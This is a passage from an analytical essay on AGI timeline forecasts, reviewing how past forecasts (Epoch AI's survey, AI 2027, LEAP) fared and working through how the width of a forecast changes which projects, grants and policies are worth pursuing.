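(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result after publishing, so the 86% may refer to an earlier figure.)

On the five technical tests, the median forecast was almost exactly right twice, too low twice and too high once. About 81% of the 80% intervals for those tests contained the outcome, so they were almost perfectly calibrated. The revenue forecast was much too low. The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

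Forecasts of FrontierMath scores show that the same people can react too little and then too much. When the survey opened, the best AI had scored 2%. OpenAI then announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Epoch AI concludes that slight over-reaction to o3 was common. Its own test put o3's score at 18.7%, so some of the over-reaction was to an announced score that turned out to be too high.

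### How AI 2027 has fared

Unlike most forecasts, AI 2027 is specific enough to grade month by month. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared its figures for 2025 with reality and found that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so events that take 12 months in the scenario take about 18 in the real world. More data raised the estimate to about 75% by July. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%. On that basis, Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed.

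The overall figure combines very different results. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. In September 2026, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company. Time horizons grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether you use the corrected version of a graph that the group had published with an error.

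The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% in February by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, or 84% with a median. They explain why they prefer the lower figures, and they deserve credit for choosing the less flattering method. But they were grading their own work, and some of the grades rest on their own estimates. For example, their measure of how much AI was speeding up research fell behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting value. By November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues thought the same measure was five months ahead of the scenario.

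*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) built its scenario around the forecasters' mode rather than their medians, which were later. Reality was therefore more likely to run slower than the scenario than faster, and they should have expected a pace of roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's. A pace below 100% doesn't mean that they overreacted.

### What repeated misses in one direction show

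If forecasters react to evidence correctly, they should err in both directions. Since 2022, most errors about AI's abilities have been in the same direction, which suggests that forecasters have reacted too little. There are three reasons to hold this conclusion less strongly than the number of misses seems to justify, and one reason to hold it anyway.

Errors with a common cause aren't separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 gave a 10% chance to very fast progress in language models. If progress was fast, each of the tournament's four AI results had a 90% chance, and otherwise they had almost none. The forecaster would give each result 9%, close to the superforecasters' average of 9.7%. Multiplying the four 9% chances together gives a chance of less than 1 in 15,000 that all four would happen, which would make the forecaster look very bad. But all four results depended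 on fast progress, so the real chance was $0.1 \times 0.9^4$, or 6.6%, which is a thousand times higher. The four errors together therefore count against the forecaster only as much as a single event with a 1-in-15 chance.

Less extreme cases follow the same rule as the AI Futures Project's three overlapping methods. If $n$ errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they carry about as much information as

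$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. Ten misses with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two.

Todd's account of his own errors fits this well. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay at the faster pace or return to the old one, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the two. That was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but the faster pace continued, and the forecasts that depended on this one question all came out too low. He also admits that he mistakenly treated going from 2% to 4% as a much smaller step than going from 10% to 20%, although the two are equal on an exponential trend.

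The choice of questions also exaggerates the pattern. When a forecast gives a distant date, you can score it before that date only if the event has already happened. The researchers' median of 2054 became a well-known miss because AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026. If AI had made no progress on those problems, no review would have included the forecast for decades. Surveys with a fixed deadline don't have this bias, because every question comes due on the same day, and the survey that Epoch AI scored gave the most balanced results.

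Forecasters have consistently underestimated what AI can do in tests and how much its makers earn, but they haven't underestimated everything. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. Americans worried about technology much less than the AI Digest's respondents expected. Todd's revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion for the leading companies, may turn out too high. The difference matters for AGI dates because definitions such as FAOL and LEAP's AGI depend on AI replacing people in whole occupations, and forecasters haven't been surprised as consistently about that.

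The best evidence that forecasters update too little comes from people who repeated an error after seeing the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of test scores between 2021 and 2023. In the first year, the forecasts of both AI experts and superforecasters were far too low. By the second year, the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. The second year strengthens the evidence because a common cause could explain one year of low forecasts much more easily than two.

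LEAP's forecasts from spring 2026 also suggest that forecasters update too little. The 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened the survey on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, which implied a doubling time of about seven months. The AI Futures Project had already estimated a doubling time of about four months, which would give about six hours by December. Todd, who says he had corrected his earlier mistakes by the end of 2025, also predicted six hours. Before the survey closed, the Mythos preview had already exceeded three hours. One strong model can cause a jump like that, but the panel had evidence of the faster trend and seems to have given it little weight.

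So readers have fair grounds to expect AI's test scores to rise faster than superforecasters and broad expert panels predict, but the record offers little evidence about how much earlier that makes AGI. Underpredicting test scores is consistent with Augenblick and Rabin's finding that forecasters revise their forecasts too much, because someone can overreact to every announcement and still, on average, assume too slow a trend.

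Among the groups Todd reviewed, it was mainly the leaders of AI companies who expected progress too soon rather than too late, and they were only slightly off. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a forecast of six to eighteen months would have been about right.

### Whether good short-term forecasters have better AGI dates

The people with the best recent record don't seem to agree about AGI. Epoch AI divided its respondents into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later, then compared their scores on the five technical tests. The later group did slightly better, averaging 0.059 against −0.014. That difference is tiny given that individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

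People who expected AGI later did expect slower progress on tests such as FrontierMath, but their forecasts overlapped heavily with those of people who expected it sooner. One good explanation, from Epoch AI, is that people can expect test scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI to take decades if they think the tests measure the wrong things. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagree in large part about what test results mean, so a year of results can't settle that question.

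The comparison also leaves out most real sceptics. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, so most of the "later" group would count as having short timelines in any general survey. They also read an AI newsletter.

The 2022 tournament had a broader range of participants and produced a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views about risks over the rest of the century. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, although the experts did better on AI. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

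Superforecasters and AI experts made very different long-term forecasts. A post by Rose Hadshar and the institute reports that superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while AI experts gave 9%. For a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test and several other tests, the superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Only a handful of AI experts answered these questions, and none of the questions has been resolved. The superforecasters' errors on test scores are a reason to doubt their 1% forecast, but it can't be scored directly until Bostrom affirms that AGI exists or the 2030 deadline passes.

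*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a public record of who was accurate. The tournaments would help most if the organisers chose questions on which people with short and long timelines disagree. For example, the two groups would probably disagree less about a FrontierMath score than about how many of an AI company's own research tasks its agents will finish without help next year, or whether the company will hire fewer engineers because of the agents.

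## How width changes what is worth doing

People have to choose projects, careers and policies long before anyone can tell which AGI forecasters were right. Those choices may change when the median forecast moves, but they can also change when the forecast gets wider or narrower around the same median.

### Adding up a project's value over every arrival date

To value a project, estimate what it would be worth if AI arrived in each possible year, multiply each estimate by the probability of that year, and add up the results. If $V(t)$ is the project's value when AI arrives at time $t$,

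$$\text{expected value} = \sum_t P(T = t) \times V(t).$$

The sum needs one more term for the case in which AI never arrives. For a project that takes $d$ years and is worth $V$ if it finishes before AI arrives and nothing otherwise, the expected value simplifies to $V \times (1 - F(d))$, where $F$ is the cumulative curve.

Suppose your median wait for AGI is eight years and the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. This "lognormal" distribution is skewed right, like most published timelines. The standard deviation of the logarithm (log-SD) sets its width. The next table compares a narrow forecast (log-SD 0.5) with a wide one (log-SD 1.2) when you can do either a one-year project worth 70 or a five-year project worth 100.

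| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 8 years | 8 years |
| 80% interval | 4 to 15 years | 1.7 to 37 years |
| Chance of arrival within 2 years | 0.3% | 12% |
| Chance of arrival within 5 years | 17% | 35% |
| Chance of arrival after 20 years | 3% | 22% |
| Expected value of the one-year project | 70 | 67 |
| Expected value of the five-year project | 83 | 65 |

The five-year project is clearly better under the narrow forecast and slightly worse under the wide one, although both forecasts have a median of eight years. The wide forecast puts much more probability before year five. The two projects tie at a log-SD of about 0.95, where the 80% interval runs from 2.4 to 27 years.

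The far end of the wide forecast's interval is 22 times as distant as the near end. Both Kokotajlo's and Ord's early 2026 forecasts have larger ratios, so the wide forecast isn't extreme.

Someone who planned only for the median year would rank the two projects the same way under both forecasts. If AI arrives in exactly eight years, both projects finish in time and the five-year one ranks first, 100 to 70. The same planner would reject any nine-year project, although it would have a 41% chance of finishing in time under the narrow forecast and 46% under the wide one. Planning only for the most likely period has the same problem. Kokotajlo gave the most likely presidential term for TED-AI only a 35% chance, so a plan made for that term alone would ignore the other 65%.

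### Ord's advice on early and late arrival

In the Forethought essay, Ord's advice for people who accept broad timelines starts with two mistakes that he thinks are common in government. Officials who hear that experts are uncertain may pick whichever credible date suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as normal because experts also find it credible that it won't. Officials may also decide to wait for the uncertainty to clear up, but Ord thinks it probably won't until AI is almost here, when only crude, hurried responses will be left.

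Ord first recommends hedging against early arrival, because the world will be least prepared then. Hedging here means putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify. Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society do far too little of this. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk do enough, and that some have gone beyond hedging to betting on early arrival.

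His second recommendation is to expect a different world if AI arrives late. If it came in 2028, the US president, the leading companies and the main technologies would probably be unchanged. By 2035, there could have been two more presidential elections, a crash among AI companies, double-digit unemployment and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the West's advanced chips. China would have had 13 years under US export controls to build its own chip industry. Large language models didn't exist nine years before Ord wrote, so the AI of 2035 could also be very different.

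Ord therefore suggests being cautious about plans that depend on today's companies and politicians, and more open to ideas that couldn't work yet. He also warns against statements that would discredit people worried about AI if nothing dramatic happened for a decade.

The third recommendation is to keep some work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members. When Allan Dafoe first told Ord about "AI governance" about ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to start the field. It now has hundreds of practitioners.

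Ord used to think it was too late to write another book. A book takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and reach enough readers to have much effect. But Ord sees only about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so the book would keep about 80% of its value, which is more than Ord had assumed.

The 80% depends heavily on the forecast. The same book would keep 83% of its value under the narrow forecast and 65% under the wide one. Under the AI Futures Project's November estimate of a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 without a deliberate slowdown, the book would keep less than 65% of its value, and perhaps much less than 35%.

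A slow project can still be the better choice if it is valuable enough to make up for the risk of finishing too late. The next table gives the minimum value it needs, as a multiple of the one-year project's value.

| Time the slower project takes | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 years | 3.1 times | 2.2 times |
| 15 years | 9.6 times | 3.2 times |
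| 20 years | 30 times | 4.3 times |

Widening a forecast makes it harder to justify a project that would finish before the median, but easier to justify one that would finish after it. A wide forecast can therefore support both hedging against early arrival, as Ord recommends, and work that takes longer than the median wait. It weakens the case for projects that take most, but not all, of the median wait.

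Ord guesses that if your best option takes five to ten years, it will still be your best option about half the time after you allow for AI timelines. He reasons that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. Under the wide forecast, the longer option would have to be 1.5 to 2.2 times as good as a one-year alternative to remain the best choice, so his guess seems reasonable for someone with that forecast.

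### Whether early arrival deserves extra weight

Ryan Greenblatt accepted Ord's broad distribution but not his advice, and thinks most people should focus on short timelines. His main reason is that work has more leverage if AI arrives soon, meaning that each unit of effort changes the outcome more. Few people are working on the problem now, so each of them matters more. It's also easier to plan for a world like today's than for an unfamiliar one. Early arrival is riskier, and Greenblatt thinks most kinds of work can achieve more when the risk is higher. People may also think more clearly about concrete, near-term events than about distant, abstract ones.

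Greenblatt also thinks early arrival is fairly likely, with about a 25% chance that AI fully automates its own research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. And work aimed at early arrival should still be useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes early.

You can test the leverage argument in the example by giving early arrival a weight. Let $w$ be the leverage of work if AI arrives within five years, divided by its leverage if AI arrives later. The one-year project is then worth

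$$70 \times [\,w \times P(1 < T \le 5) + P(T > 5)\,].$$

The five-year project stays at $100 \times P(T > 5)$, because it pays only if AI arrives later.

| Leverage weight $w$ | One-year project, narrow forecast | One-year project, wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 56 |
| 1 | 70 | 67 |
| 2 | 82 | 89 |
| 3 | 94 | 110 |
| *Five-year project, at any weight* | *83* | *65* |

The one-year project is the better choice if $w$ is above 0.91 under the wide forecast, or above 2 under the narrow one. The wider forecast therefore makes quick work much easier to justify, but choosing still requires an estimate of leverage.

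The same calculation works, roughly, for Ord's and Greenblatt's forecasts. Ord gives a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years, so the one-year project is the better choice only if early arrival has a weight of at least about 2. If Greenblatt's two probabilities come from a lognormal distribution, the threshold is only about 0.5. Ord and Greenblatt could agree on a weight of 1.5 and still choose different projects. Their forecasts differ partly because they disagree about dates and partly because full automation of AI research, which Greenblatt forecasts, is an easier milestone than Ord's transformative AI.

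In 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. He reports this change in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, where he warns that such guesses are "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning they tend to change when he thinks about them again.

The example so far assumes that the one-year project keeps all of its value if AI arrives late. With equal leverage at every date, the one-year project leads by only about two points under the wide forecast, so the five-year project would be ahead if late arrival reduced the one-year project's value by just over 4%. If early arrival has twice the leverage, the one-year project wins as long as late arrival leaves it with half of its value.

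Greenblatt's claim about transfer seems right for work such as safety research, which also trains people who can later work on other problems. It seems weaker for public campaigns. A campaign built on the claim that AGI will arrive by 2028 could lose credibility by 2035, which is the danger Ord warned about.

### What the leverage weight might be

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, compares scenarios in which AI fully automates its own research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It splits the benefit of preventing an AI takeover into two factors, how much your work reduces the chance of a takeover and how good the future would be without one. The second factor matters because preventing a takeover achieves less if a small group of people then seizes power.

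Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the second factor by multiplying four probabilities: avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining.

| Arrival by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

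(Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which makes the drop after 2035 a little smaller.)

Taylor and MacAskill both estimate that the future would go best if AGI arrived in 2035. They think a 2027 arrival would give institutions less time to react, making it easier for a few people to seize power. By 2045, they expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence over AI. Preventing a takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 by Taylor's estimates, and 1.54 times by MacAskill's.

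If you could reduce the risk equally at either date, your leverage weight would be 1 divided by those ratios, or 0.78 for Taylor's and 0.65 for MacAskill's. The five-year project would then be the better choice even under the wide forecast. If you could reduce the risk twice as much in 2027, the weights would double to about 1.6 and 1.3, and the one-year project would be better. This calculation is crude because it uses 2027 for every arrival in the next five years and 2035 for every later one, but it shows how much the choice depends on what you can do at short notice.

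Which part of the range to focus on varies from person to person. The Forethought note recommends that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately focus on the shorter end of a two- to ten-year range. It recommends that funders who want to prevent an AI takeover look closer to 2035, because nobody could start enough projects and train enough people to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully on safety by the end of 2027. If progress towards superintelligence is slower, funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers. For improving the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, the note tentatively favours focusing on arrivals more than ten years away, when humanity has a better chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

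A longer wait also gives the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, time to grow. It has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and if that continued, it would have two to six times the resources after eight years. But by then other people would also be working on AI risk and might have taken the best opportunities, and the community would probably have less influence over the leading AI projects.

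Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in their numbers, admitting that a slightly different model, or estimates made on a different day, could easily have put the best future in 2027. Their note gives good reasons to doubt that early arrival has more leverage for everyone, but only weak evidence for any particular weight.

Greenblatt's position is closer to the note's than it first seems. By "most people" he means most of the labour supply after adjusting for quality. That gives extra weight to experienced people, whom the note also steers towards focusing on early arrival. He is also sympathetic to the idea that work on improving the future has more leverage if AI comes late. The leverage argument is therefore strongest for someone who is ready to do useful work this year, and gives a student or a large foundation much less reason to abandon slower plans.

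### Actions that are good at any date

Holly Elmore argues in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) that most forecast updates don't matter to anyone with a strong plan. If every small change in the forecast would alter your plan, the plan is probably too fragile. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to stop the development of the most advanced AI until it is safe to continue, and she thinks a pause is a good idea whether AI arrives in three years or fifteen.

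Elmore has seen people give up projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which usually turned out worse. They assumed that work finished after the median year wouldn't count, and they ignored what the projects would achieve along the way.

The example supports this criticism. Suppose the five-year project delivers a value of 20 at the end of each year instead of 100 at the end of the fifth. Its expected value becomes 94 under the narrow forecast and 80 under the wide one, so it beats the one-year project under both. Before abandoning slow work because a forecast has widened, it is worth checking whether the work could deliver some of its benefits earlier.

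Small shifts in the median don't change the choice either. Under the narrow forecast, moving the median from eight years to seven reduces the value of the original five-year project from 83 to 75, which is still more than 70. The median has to fall to about six and a half years before the one-year project is worth as much.

But an action can be equally good at every date without being the best choice. Suppose a third option takes only a few weeks and is worth 60 whenever AI arrives. It is worth 23 less than the best alternative under the narrow forecast and only 7 less under the wide one.

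Someone who can't decide which forecast to believe might do better with the five-year project, even though its value depends on the date. It scores about 2 points lower than the best choice if the wide forecast is right, while the one-year project scores about 13 points lower than the best choice if the narrow forecast is right. These figures are specific to the example, but they show that an action whose value is steady across dates isn't necessarily the safest choice when it's unclear which forecast is right.

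The replies to Elmore list decisions that do depend on dates. One commenter, tlevin, asks whether the current US administration will make the main decisions about AI, whether the people in charge will remember what campaigners said in 2025, and whether graduate school is worth the years away from more direct work. Dates also affect when philanthropists should spend their money and whether research on today's AI will apply to the systems that matter most.

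Todd agrees with Elmore that nobody should revise their plans month by month. But he thinks people can increase their leverage roughly tenfold by spending years building skills, organisations or movements, enough to outweigh a substantial risk of being too late. A tenfold gain would exceed every threshold in the earlier table except the one for a 20-year project under the narrow forecast.

Even the value of a pause campaign may depend on its timing. David Kristoffersson relayed the researcher Carl Shulman's worry that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving extremely fast and a pause would matter most. Elmore thinks trying to time the campaign so precisely is too clever, and that people will respond better to a future accident if they have already heard of a pause. Another reply quotes the AI researcher Evan Hubinger, who argues that political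 success increases influence instead of using it up.

Campaigning now is worth less when AI is far away if Shulman is right, though an early success could help to win later ones if Hubinger is right. Either way, people who agree that a pause would be good at any date may still need a forecast to decide which politicians to approach, how quickly to spend money and whether to build a movement slowly. Elmore's argument is strongest for large policy questions. As David Manheim said in the discussion, a country facing 90% unemployment needs the same policies whether it has five years or seven.

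### When good news is bad

Climate economists have studied a similar problem. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would "likely" cause between 2°C and 4.5°C of eventual warming. In 2013, it lowered the bottom of the range to 1.5°C and left the top unchanged. Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty* that this change may have been bad news, even though it sounds like good news.

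Each extra degree of warming does more damage than the one before. In *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty*, Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018) therefore consider an even chance of 2°C or 4°C far worse than a certain 3°C. If damage grows with the square of the warming, the average damage from that even chance is the same as the damage from a certain 3.16°C.

Freeman and colleagues work through two distributions that roughly match the IPCC's reports.

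| Eventual warming | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9°C | | 4% |
| 1.4°C | 7% | 13% |
| 1.75°C | 10% | 10% |
| 3°C | 66% | |
| 3.25°C | | 56% |
| 4.75°C | 13% | 13% |
| 6.25°C | 4% | 4% |

The average warming falls from 3.12°C to 3.08°C, low outcomes become more likely, and the worst outcomes are no more likely than before. Yet society should be willing to pay more to avoid warming. In the model they use for this case, that willingness depends on the average of the squared warming, which rises from 10.88 to 11.00. If $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, the news is bad whenever

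$$\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 - \sigma_{\text{old}}^2 > \mu_{\text{old}}^2 - \mu_{\text{new}}^2.$$

In other words, the increase in the variance outweighs the fall in the squared mean.

Their more general result concerns a "mean-preserving spread", which widens a distribution without changing its average. If damage rises faster and faster with warming, such a spread increases the amount society should pay, even if people don't mind risk. The proof assumes that warming is independent of economic growth.

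With AGI, the danger is having too little time to prepare. If each extra year of preparation reduces harm by less than the year before, an arrival a few years early adds more harm than an equally late one removes. Suppose an arrival today would cause 100 units of harm, and every five years of preparation halve it. If AGI is certain to arrive in ten years, it causes 25 units. If it is equally likely to arrive in 4 or 18 years, it causes about 33 on average, even though the average wait is a year longer.

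The same thing happens with the two lognormal forecasts. Moving from the narrow forecast to the wide one lengthens the average wait from 9 years to 16. Expected harm still rises from 34 to 36, because the extra chance of arrival in the next few years adds more harm than the extra chance of a very long wait removes.

This result depends on how harm changes with time. Suppose society needs ten years to prepare, and any earlier arrival is equally disastrous. Widening the forecast then lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 57%. If society needs only five years, widening raises the chance from 17% to 35%. Nobody knows which of these assumptions about harm is closest to the truth, and Taylor and MacAskill's estimates for 2045 suggest that extra time may eventually stop improving the future.

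Freeman and colleagues also found that greater uncertainty may no longer justify paying more today if warming is strongly correlated with economic growth, because the worst warming would then happen to the richest generations. AI could have a similar exception. The Forethought note suggests that current AI may be unusually safe because it learns about human values from human writing. If early arrival would probably involve that kind of AI, it might be less harmful than we would expect from the shortage of time alone.

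Wagner and Zeckhauser give another reason not to celebrate too soon. A surprisingly low temperature is welcome, but it also means that scientists understand the climate less well than they thought. Similarly, an unexpected slowdown in AI is a reason to expect AGI later and to doubt the model that failed to predict the slowdown.

A wider AGI forecast can be good news. If the late end moves from 2050 to 2080 and the chance of arrival in each of the next ten years stays the same or falls, you have more time to prepare and no added risk of AGI arriving within the decade. Readers who care about preparation should therefore compare the old and new probabilities for the next few years before reacting to the width.

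### When a narrower forecast should concentrate effort

One person often has to choose a single project, but a foundation or a whole field can divide its resources. Suppose a funder supports some work that pays only if AI arrives within five years and some that pays only if it arrives later. If each doubling of the money for either kind adds the same amount of value, and $p$ is the chance of arrival within five years, the best share for early arrival is

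$$\frac{pw}{pw + (1 - p)}.$$

If leverage is equal at all dates, the share spent on early arrival equals the probability of early arrival. With a weight above 1, the funder should spend a larger share than that, which is what Ord means by hedging.

| Forecast | Share for early arrival if $w$ = 0.65 | If $w$ = 1 | If $w$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median 8 years, narrow | 12% | 17% | 30% |
| Median 8 years, wide | 26% | 35% | 52% |
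| Median 4 years, wide | 47% | 57% | 73% |
| Median 2 years, narrow | 95% | 97% | 98% |

The forecast in the bottom row justifies putting nearly everything into one kind of work. Almost all of the probability is within five years, so the leverage weight hardly matters. Under that forecast, the original five-year project would be worth only 3, compared with 64 for the one-year project. A forecast that narrows around eight years also justifies concentrating effort, but on slower work. The funder should still keep 12% to 30% for early arrival.

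A forecast can also narrow in years while giving a funder less reason to concentrate spending. If the wide forecast's median moves from eight years to four, its 80% interval shrinks from about 35 years to 18, but its relative width doesn't change. The chance of arrival within five years rises from 35% to 57%, so with equal leverage, the best split goes from roughly one third and two thirds to nearly even. The Metaculus forecast for general AI narrowed in much the same way after October 2025.

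If only the late end of a forecast moves, most plans should stay the same. Lifland's August forecast gave AC a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. If he moved that date to 2045 and kept his probabilities for the next 15 years, the value of a five-year project would not change, because it depends only on the chance of arrival in the first five years. Someone planning to spend 30 years building a research field would have more reason to reconsider.

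The cause of the narrowing matters too, since a pool can narrow because its members copied one another or because a dissenter left. But you don't need to be sure that the narrowing is genuine to act on it. Suppose your forecast has narrowed around the same eight-year median, and you suspect that the old, wide one was right. Leaving aside any losses from switching projects, the five-year project is still the better choice unless you are at least 87% sure that the narrowing was a mistake. It does 13 points better than the one-year project if the narrow forecast is right, and only 2 points worse if the wide one is.

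Relying on the most likely dates is riskier when a mistake could be catastrophic. A government that stopped preparing for early arrival because a forecast had narrowed around 2034 would save some money if the forecast was right. If powerful AI arrived sooner, the government could face it without a plan, and a 10% chance of that could easily outweigh the savings. A narrower forecast is a good reason to move researchers and money between useful projects, but not to cancel low-cost preparations for dates that now look unlikely.

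## When to revise a plan and how to report the forecast

In the example from the last section, widening the forecast took the one-year project from 13 points behind the five-year project to about 2 points ahead. Someone choosing for the first time should therefore take the one-year project. Someone already working on the five-year project has to count the cost of switching too, such as time spent learning new work or the loss of a funder's trust. If $A$ is the current project, $B$ the alternative and $C$ the cost of switching, it makes sense to switch only if

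$$V_{\text{new}}(B) - V_{\text{new}}(A) > C,$$

where both values come from the new forecast. If switching costs 7 points, moving to the one-year project leaves an expected value of 60, while staying is worth 65. Two people with the same forecast can therefore be right to work on different projects.

In this example, widening alone could never justify switching to the one-year project if the switch loses 7 points, because with the median fixed at eight years, that project never leads by more than about 2 points. To justify the switch, the median would have to fall to about six and a half years, if the forecast stayed as wide in proportion to the median. But if a wide forecast narrows around eight years, switching from the one-year project to the five-year one is justified, because it gives $83 - 7 = 76$ points instead of 70.

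Past effort is a reason to stay with a project only because it brings the result closer. Someone two years into the five-year project needs only three more, which raises its expected value under the wide forecast from 65 to 79. Four months of progress would be enough to cancel the one-year project's lead, even with no switching cost.

People who reconsider their project at every model release can switch repeatedly and take a loss each time. The AI Futures Project's medians moved later in January 2026 and earlier in April. Someone who switched to slower work in January and returned to their original work in April would have lost 14 points with no change in what they were working on. Carlsmith's point about predictable updates also applies here. A plan made in 2026 should already assume that better models are coming, so a release that only confirms this is no reason to change the plan. Writing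 down in advance which results would change the plan makes it easier to ignore the others.

### What waiting is worth

You could wait for better information before choosing. Suppose you think the narrow and wide forecasts are equally likely to be right, and you could find out which one is.

| Choice | Value if the narrow forecast is right | Value if the wide forecast is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
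| Start the one-year project now | 70 | 67 | 69 |
| Start the five-year project now | 83 | 65 | 74 |
| Learn the answer today, then choose | 83 | 67 | 75 |
| Learn the answer in a year, then choose | 72 | 61 | 67 |

An immediate answer would add only about 1 point, because the five-year project does nearly as well as the alternative even if the wide forecast is right. Waiting a year for the answer loses about 7 points, since both projects would finish a year later and AI might arrive first. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the answer comes within about six weeks.

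You could also start the five-year project and keep following the news. If you learned after a year that the wide forecast was right, continuing it would still be better than switching to a one-year project. Measured from the start, continuing is worth 65 and switching at that point is worth 61. Waiting is more valuable before a large, irreversible step. A foundation about to spend its whole endowment has a better reason to wait a month for a new measurement than a researcher choosing a first project.

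For AGI, the answer may not come in time to help. Like Ord, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that experts may disagree until events settle the question. Some preparations also take years. Governments could wait for job losses before paying out more in unemployment benefits, but they would have to start the necessary legislative and administrative work years earlier. The same is true of retraining programmes and of benefits that workers can take from job to job.

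The review also gives the case against preparing too much. Badly designed early rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage useful research, and the inventions lost this way can't be counted. This is a good reason to delay burdensome rules when the evidence for them is weak, but a much weaker reason to delay training government experts or building ways to test AI systems, which would be useful whether AGI came in 2030 or 2050.

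### Plans that depend on dates or capabilities

A government could plan to tighten security at AI companies either in 2029 or once AI can complete a certain kind of task. A date is easier to fit into budgets and elections, but the government will act at the wrong time if the forecast behind it is wrong. With a capability trigger, the response comes sooner if AI progresses faster and later if it progresses more slowly.

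*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes reassessing a plan when AI completes multi-week software projects without human help, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. But the paper advises against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests designed to last for years, and no single result changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a threshold means once AI has crossed it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Triggers are therefore more useful for setting a deadline to review the plan than for fixing the outcome of that review in advance.

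The trigger also has to come early enough. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build and must be ready when AI reaches an 80% time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, 18 months is 4.5 doublings, so work has to start when the horizon reaches

$$\frac{2{,}000}{2^{4.5}} \approx 88 \text{ hours},$$

a little over two working weeks. If the doubling time then fell to 2 months, the same trigger would give only nine months' warning and the safeguard would be half finished. Choosing a capability trigger still requires a forecast of how fast AI will improve, even if it doesn't require a date for AGI.

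The two approaches work best together. A foundation can review its grants every January and hold an extra review if AI reaches the chosen level between reviews. The fixed date protects the foundation if a poorly chosen measure causes the trigger to fail.

### What three arguments from November 2026 depend on

A forecast alone can't show that an action is worthwhile. A government may know that an event has a 20% chance of happening without knowing whether a new law would lower that chance. A reader can test how much an argument depends on its timeline by moving the forecast several years later and checking which parts still hold.

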